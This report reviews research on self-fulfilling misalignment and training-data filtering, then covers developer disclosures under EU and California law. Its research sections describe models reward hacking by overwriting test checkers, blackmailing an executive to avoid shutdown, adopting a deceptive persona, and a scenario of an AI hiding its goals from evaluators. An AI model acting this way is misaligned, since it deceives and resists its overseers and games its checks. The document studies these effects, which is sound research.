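Some researchers want to filter out text, such as a novel in which a ship's computer murders the crew, because it might affect a model's dispositions. In science fiction, news reports and research papers, artificial minds often lie to people or resist being switched off. A model trained on such text might do the same when it acts as an AI assistant, because that is the most likely behaviour for the character it is playing. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

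Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless demonstration of the mechanism. Researchers trained a model on statements that the company Latent makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

According to *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment*, Beren Millidge had argued by May 2024 for removing text about alignment, and another writer suggested in January of that year that developers add fiction about AI role models. In March 2025, Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, called for experiments to test the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis and compare remedies.

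Turner told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". Many misdeeds that researchers find in models closely match ones that people had already described online. The descriptions may have caused the misdeeds, the writers may have predicted them correctly, or researchers may test only for what they expect. A science-fiction writer who commented on the article thought the writers had been right. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a capable system could work that out without training on stories about it.

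### Documents that describe cheating

Anthropic ran one of the first direct tests, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The test concerned reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success while defeating its purpose. For example, a model that writes code might replace the program that checks its work with one that always reports a pass.

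Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents for the experiment. One described a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it can, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without giving examples of it. The team trained several base models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks on which they could cheat.

In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the "always" documents and fell to 3.5% with the "never" documents. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the "always" documents and fell to 2.9% with the "never" documents. Two smaller models were exceptions, as one did not get worse with the "always" documents and the other did not improve with the "never" documents. The measure is also rather loose, since it counted exaggerating a phone's features in a product review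 as a hack, even though the request practically called for exaggeration.

Overwriting the test program is a clearer case of cheating, but it was very rare. After minimal post-training that taught only the answer format, Haiku tried it in 0.09% of cases with the "always" documents and 0.02% without them. More realistic post-training reduced these rates to zero or nearly zero. Some weaker effects remained, such as a difference in how often a model agreed with a user's politics.

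A further experiment suggests that the documents can have a delayed effect. The researchers took models that, after post-training, almost never reasoned about how to maximise reward, and trained them on tasks that rewarded cheating. Such reasoning then became much more common in the models that had trained on the "always" documents than in the others.

*Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes from this study that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those failures more likely. That goes further than the evidence, because Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens on one subject, repeated them three times and put them at the end of pretraining. They warn that this made the facts artificially prominent. On the web, the same ideas are scattered through trillions of tokens.

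### Taking AI out of the corpus

A more realistic test has to change pretraining itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, also worked on this study, and its unfiltered model reuses the earlier project's pretrained model.

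The filter is a blocklist with two kinds of rule. The first removes any document that contains a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". The second removes a document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from a list of negative terms, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents. The team replaced these with repeated copies of documents that had passed.

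To design the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI or another non-human intelligence in conflict with people. They wanted the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. Because they chose the terms using these documents, recall on other text could be lower.

Precision was a minor concern. The filter removed, for example, a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course. Its negative terms include "goals", so it would probably also remove a school's report on a robot football match. Tice and colleagues say the filter is likely unsuitable for commercial training, but it served their purpose of removing nearly all the text about AI.

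### Four thousand dilemmas

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from published material on AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The team asked the models every question in four wordings, with the answers in both orders.

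Of these questions, 2,671 come from articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first group, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation, almost 15 million in all. The AI behaves well in about half of them and badly in the rest. The documents are written as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The textbook questions have no documents of their own, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios used to write the training text.

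Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus, one with the good examples added and one with the bad. The added examples made up about 1% of the tokens. Another model was trained on the filtered corpus plus the good examples. All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the post-trained columns, the prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

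| Training text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

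### Why adding beat removing

Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook ones. After post-training, the advantage shrank to 6 and 8 points. Good examples lowered the base model's rate by about 35 points, and 24 of those remained after post-training.

Filtering made little difference once the corpus included the good examples. It improved the post-trained model's result on the article questions from 9.3% to 7.3%, but when the prompt didn't describe the model, the filtered version did slightly worse (15.6% against 13.2%). The main comparison in an earlier account of the study, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, could not separate the effect of filtering from that of the good examples, because the examples were added only to filtered text.

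Tice and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because their good documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A filtered model has seen almost nothing about what an AI does when the stakes are high, so it has few examples of either good or bad behavior to follow.

The comparison does favour adding, though, because the good documents were written for this test. There were about 2,800 for each article question, and the textbook questions cover much the same subjects. The filter deleted text broadly, without targeting particular questions. A result with fiction shows how much this difference matters. The team had public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, and added 5,219 of these texts to midtraining. They helped far less than the targeted documents. Most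 of the words in a novel describe people and places, which have little in common with the subjects of the test questions, such as an AI's decision about its successor.

Adding good examples is also more convenient than filtering. Another version of the model received good examples only in an extra billion tokens at the end of training, half of which were synthetic. It chose the misaligned action in under 1% of cases as a base model and 9.4% after post-training, about the same as the model that received good examples throughout. Generating a billion synthetic tokens with commercial models cost roughly $500, while training one model from scratch cost about $35,000. A developer can therefore try new documents on an existing model, but has to train a new one to test a pretraining filter.

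Bad examples spread throughout training raised the base model's rate only slightly, and after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Li and colleagues similarly found that toxic text can make later correction easier. But when the team added bad examples only at the end, the base model's rate rose to 74%, and the post-trained model remained worse than the unfiltered one, at 43%. So the benefit depends on timing, and nobody has a good explanation for it yet.

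### The cost in general ability

Filtering had almost no effect on general ability. Averaged over seven tests, the post-trained models scored 49% without the filter and 48% with it. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%.

Tice and colleagues call the drop in the average score minimal, but some individual scores fell much more. With good examples throughout, the score on easy school science questions fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, it fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The model with bad examples throughout scored 54% on PIQA, so the drop probably didn't depend on whether the examples were good or bad. The cause could be the synthetic text itself, the changed order of the data or chance, since the team had the budget for only one training run per mixture.

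### What the answers measure

The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Each question appears with its answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position.

This preference can't easily explain the whole gap. For most prompts, the base models chose the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. If a model chose it 60% of the time, position would decide about a fifth of the questions, which would raise a rate of 31% only to about 35%. But the unfiltered model may also have guessed more often for other reasons, so its score is weak evidence that it had learned to expect hostility. The 74% rate after bad examples were added late in training is much stronger evidence that documents can teach a model to expect hostility, since guessing can't produce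 a rate that high.

Telling the post-trained unfiltered model in the prompt that it was an AI assistant raised its rate from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model's rate stayed at 31%, as the hypothesis predicts. But the same sentence made no difference to the model trained on bad examples throughout, which should have shown the largest rise.

Models trained without the special documents can also do well on these questions. Olmo 2, which is about the same size but had different training data and post-training, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time under the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt. A better general training recipe may therefore work as well as the good examples did, at least on this test.

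More fundamentally, a model that picks the better of two described actions may still behave badly, for example by cheating on a long programming task where nobody spells out the choice. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action in under 1% of cases under an ordinary prompt and in 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so it can recognise the right answer without being committed to it.

The good examples did not consistently protect the models when the team trained them further on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Such training can make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. It appeared in all four main models, and no training mixture did consistently better than the others. Harmless further training on code and multiple-choice questions left the models' misalignment rates roughly unchanged.

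### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 good documents, another on 230,000 bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and programming problems, but omitted safety training because it could have masked the effect of the documents.

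On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but all of them did well and the differences were smaller. That order did not hold in seven tests of conversation. Both kinds of document gave results at least as good as no documents, and on most tests the bad ones worked about as well as the good ones. The good documents gave better results in a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones on a set of difficult moral trade-offs.

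In the third group of tests, the models carried out tasks in which they could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming problems. The average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make a model focus more on alignment as a subject, however the AI in them behaves. It also raises the possibility that the documents make a model better at detecting when it is being tested, which would be less welcome.

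This is the most serious evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis. If models copied whatever AI characters do in their training text, the bad documents should have made their behavior worse. However, the experiment did not filter anything and used only 340 million tokens of each kind. It shows that a small amount of this material late in training has little influence on a capable model's actions, but exposure to web text throughout training could still have an effect.

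Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, found a more lasting effect with a different subject and a better control. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents expressing concern for animals and another on documents about urban density. After further training to follow instructions, the copy trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on a test about harm to animals, and the other scored 44.8%. Both copies were trained on extra documents, so extra training alone can't explain the gap, but the test again measured answers rather than actions.

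### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has made the strongest claim about natural text, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The article describes an Anthropic test in which an executive at a fictional company plans to shut down an AI that has access to the company's email, and the AI finds evidence there that he is having an affair. Earlier Claude models blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so in testing.

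The company said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text about evil AI that wants to preserve itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that documents about Claude's constitution (its written principles) and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment, even though they had little in common with the tests. This result is more encouraging than OpenAI's or the one from the rewritten novels.

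This result still doesn't establish what caused the blackmail. Training on good stories could reduce the behaviour even if it had some other cause, and Anthropic also trained its models to explain why some actions are better than others. Finding the cause would require a comparison with a similar model that had never trained on stories about evil AI. Tice and colleagues attempted this on a much smaller scale.

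The Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's safety report on those models, describes a more specific case. According to Transformer, one of the models sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had trained on published transcripts of an earlier Anthropic experiment. Those transcripts were real documents rather than text written to test the hypothesis. But they showed an earlier Claude model being deceptive, so they provide less evidence about the effects of novels or essays.

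### What a filtered model would not know

As with toxic text, a filter may remove knowledge that a model needs in order to behave well. Tice and colleagues found a sign of this when their filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one on a personality test for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to guesses. Post-training removed most of the difference.

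A model that knows little about how AI misbehaves would also be worse at some useful work, such as checking another model's code for sabotage or helping researchers study deception. Filtering toxic text made the early models worse at recognising abuse. Removing text about misbehaving AI could have a similar effect, but the scenario questions don't test whether a model can spot deception by another system.

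Some narrower filters avoid much of this problem. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI security, argues in the Transformer article for removing discussions of the measures developers use to catch misbehaving models. A misaligned model would then have to work out how to evade them on its own, and might make a mistake that gives it away. Tice and colleagues likewise see a case for removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Both proposals treat such text as hazardous knowledge, like a laboratory procedure, so their value doesn't depend on whether stories about AI shape a model's character.

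## What developers disclose about filtering, and what the law asks

These experiments have published thresholds, error rates and comparison models. Companies that sell language models publish far less about filtering their own training data, often only a sentence or two in a model's safety report (called a system card or model card).

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report

OpenAI gives the most specific list of the three. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using safety classifiers and the company's Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful text, to filter out child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI also tried to reduce the amount of personal information in the data. The company says most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because a data filter can't deal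 with harms that depend on context. The experiments on toxic text also suggest this.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company reused GPT-4o's weapons filters, mainly to remove text about hazardous biology. Reusing the filters saves work, but their error rates may be different on gpt-oss's training text, which focused on science and code.

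OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This is much milder than removal, because a model that would have trained on a paper four times might still train on it twice, which is enough to learn something from it.

Some filtering happens before any classifier runs. In a document on privacy, OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out whole websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, as well as sites that mainly collect personal data.

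Anthropic is less specific. The training data section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one sentence on data filtering, which mentions "deduplication and classification" but not what the classifiers look for. Anthropic's researchers had published their experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge a year earlier, but the company does not say in this section whether it uses such a filter in its products.

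According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company filters pornographic and violent content and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse "on a case-by-case basis". The card for a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, only refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information about training data.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for Google's downloadable models. Google's policies for Gemma's answers rule out medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, but the report does not make clear whether Google also applied that rule to the training data. If it did, the filter would have to deal with old advertisements for cough remedies.

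The table summarises what each document's passage on training data discloses. (The row for GPT-6 Astra comes from a legal disclosure described below.)

| Model | What the developer filters | Method | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Child sexual abuse material, hate, violence, weapons information, personal information | Moderation API and classifiers | Not given |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | GPT-4o's weapons filters, less use of some datasets | Several biology-related datasets roughly halved |
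| GPT-6 Astra | Unsafe and illegal content, personal information, some piracy sites | Possibly keyword rules, file matching and classifiers | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Duplicates, other categories not named | "Classification" | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Duplicates, pornography, violence, child sexual abuse material | Not described | Not given |
| Gemma 3 | Harmful content | Not described | "Considerable" |

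None of these passages compares a filtered model with an unfiltered copy, so they don't show how much the filters contributed to the models' safety. Some developers describe their methods more fully. For example, the report on the Chinese model JoyAI-LLM Flash describes an address filter for malicious sites and a separate classifier for sensitive content.

### The Beam report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is an example of a detailed company disclosure. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its pretraining text.

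Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion. The next table shows what happened to the text of the English pages. The company processed pages in other languages separately.

| Stage | Tokens left | Removed at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After exact deduplication | 111.0 trillion | – |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 52.7 trillion | 52.6% |
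| Simple rules | 19.5 trillion | 63.0% |
| Quality classifiers | 9.7 trillion | 50.0% |

These steps removed 91% of the tokens. The report's version of this table has no row for sexual content or personal data, so it doesn't show how much Reflection AI removed in either category.

To choose its rules, the company had a language model score a sample of documents for quality. It then calculated the efficiency of each possible filter F:

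e(F) = (average quality of the text kept − average quality before filtering) / share of tokens removed

Deleting text at random has an expected efficiency of zero, because it leaves the average quality score unchanged. A filter that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average score by 0.2 has an efficiency of 2. The same formula would work for a safety filter if the scores measured harm instead of quality.

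Reflection AI also compared its quality classifier with two others on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. FineWeb-Edu's widely used classifier scored 0.52, DCLM's scored 0.65 and Reflection AI's scored 0.91. Similar figures for the filter on sexual content would show whether it removes medical advice along with pornography.

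The company tests every change to its pretraining data on a series of models of increasing size. It measures how much computation a model trained on the old data would need to reach the same loss as one trained on the new data, and treats differences of up to 5% as noise. If it applied this test to its safety filters, it already knows roughly how much they reduce general ability, but loss on ordinary text doesn't measure whether a filter makes a model safer.

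The finished model refused harmful requests or steered away from them 88.9% of the time, and it complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those results also reflect extensive safety training after pretraining, so they can't be used to judge the filter.

### What outsiders can check in an open corpus

The Allen Institute lets anyone download the training data for its Olmo models, and O'Brien and colleagues released their data along with their filtered and unfiltered models. An outsider can search such a corpus for a virology paper, count the documents that mention gay people, or run a different classifier and compare the results.

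A company could truthfully have described C4's blocklist as "keyword-based filtering of offensive content" without revealing that it also removed harmless pages and text in minority dialects. Dodge and colleagues found these losses in their audit of C4 because they could rebuild the corpus without the filter.

Researchers can't do this kind of check with open weights alone. They can test gpt-oss on biology, but if it scores poorly, they can't tell whether the weapons filter, the reduced datasets or later training caused the low score. To separate these causes, they would need the data or a copy of the model trained without the filter.

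### The European summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and calls it a "common minimal baseline".

The duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when it began. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the Commission, can check compliance and order corrections. The Commission won't audit the content, though it can act on complaints or on warnings from its scientific panel.

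In the template's data processing section, providers describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and, in general terms, how they remove illegal content. They can add more information in each section but don't have to, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Much of the material discussed in this report is legal, including most virology papers, Victorian treatises on race and novels about murderous computers, so a provider could complete the template without mentioning any filter for such material.

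OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's most capable public model, describes measures against illegal content that "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it cannot identify new ones. The summary also mentions safety filtering of web text without listing the categories filtered. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest range on the form.

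Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" in a single sentence about illegal content. It also says that some of the training text came from physical texts the company had acquired, which fits reports of book scanning.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It repeats the filtering categories from the Gemini 3 Pro model card, but says that processing "may involve" such filtering, where the card says that it "involves" it case by case. Neither document specifies which models' data Google filtered for violence.

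A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic state in their summaries that they have signed it. The code's safety and security chapter lists filtering training data as one example of how to reduce risk, but doesn't set a standard for how well a filter has to work.

### How the published summaries rate

Many providers waited until enforcement was close to publish their training-data summaries. The digital-policy group Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only brief descriptions of the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before enforcement began, and Google's summary for the Gemma 4 models is dated 31 July.

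Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a method for grading developers' public summaries of their training content in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of them work, uses it to grade each summary for transparency and usefulness. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness.

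They object to phrases such as "may use" because the reader can't tell whether the company took the action. They also found that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. This is a serious gap in a section about illegal content, though it doesn't prove that xAI leaves such material in.

AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. PleIAs, the company behind Common Corpus, received the highest grades for two of its small models. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark each got a C and a D+. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. These grades cover the whole summary, including copyright and data sources, so they aren't ratings of the companies' filters.

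The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find. One of them is gpt-oss, although its model card describes a safety filter more specifically than most published summaries do. The lab calls the list preliminary, and some of these models may have summaries that the researchers missed. In August they found some summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation.

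### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), developers of generative AI for public use in the state must publish "high-level" information about their training data, but the law doesn't define "high-level". The law may apply to more than the largest companies, since Goodwin (2026) advises businesses that substantially modify someone else's model to check whether it covers them.

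The legal news service Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published statements by the deadline, and that the law sets no specific penalty for companies that don't comply.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than a page long and covers all of the company's generative systems together. It mentions steps to reduce personal information and techniques to improve performance and accuracy, but not safety filtering. OpenAI describes safety filters in its system cards and European summaries, so the omission doesn't mean it has none. Other companies that have published only one short statement may also use safety filters they haven't disclosed.

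The law's wording is partly responsible. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring precision about when a dataset was first used, but not about dangerous material in it, such as information on biological weapons, or the steps taken to remove that material.

### Why companies disclose so little

One reason is competition, since a good filter takes time and money to develop and the choice of data can give a company an advantage over its rivals. xAI sued California over the disclosure law, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance weakens this argument. But the two companies' statements were so general that they mainly show how little a company has to reveal.

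Disclosure can also create legal risks. In December 2025 an OpenAI lawyer urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The New York Times was already suing the company for copyright infringement. Publishing safety figures could create a similar risk, because a company that reports 95% recall for illegal images is also admitting that some probably remained.

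Publishing every detail could also help people evade or undo a filter. Someone who knows the exact blocklist can reword a page to get past it, and a list of deleted biology papers would show an attacker which ones to add back by fine-tuning. This is a good reason to withhold the list of terms or documents, but a much weaker reason to withhold the categories, the share of text removed or the filter's error rates.

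Open Future (2024) accepts that trade secrets deserve some protection but argues that they shouldn't excuse developers from all disclosure, because outsiders need information about the data to audit a model or reproduce research. Without it, they can't tell whether a filter removed 10% or 90% of hazardous documents, or which harmless texts it also removed.

A company could answer many of these objections without releasing its corpus. It could publish how much text each safety filter removed, the filter's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample, and the results of small models trained with and without the filter. Reflection AI already publishes figures of this kind for its quality filters. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's numbers, unless an independent auditor could examine the data in confidence.
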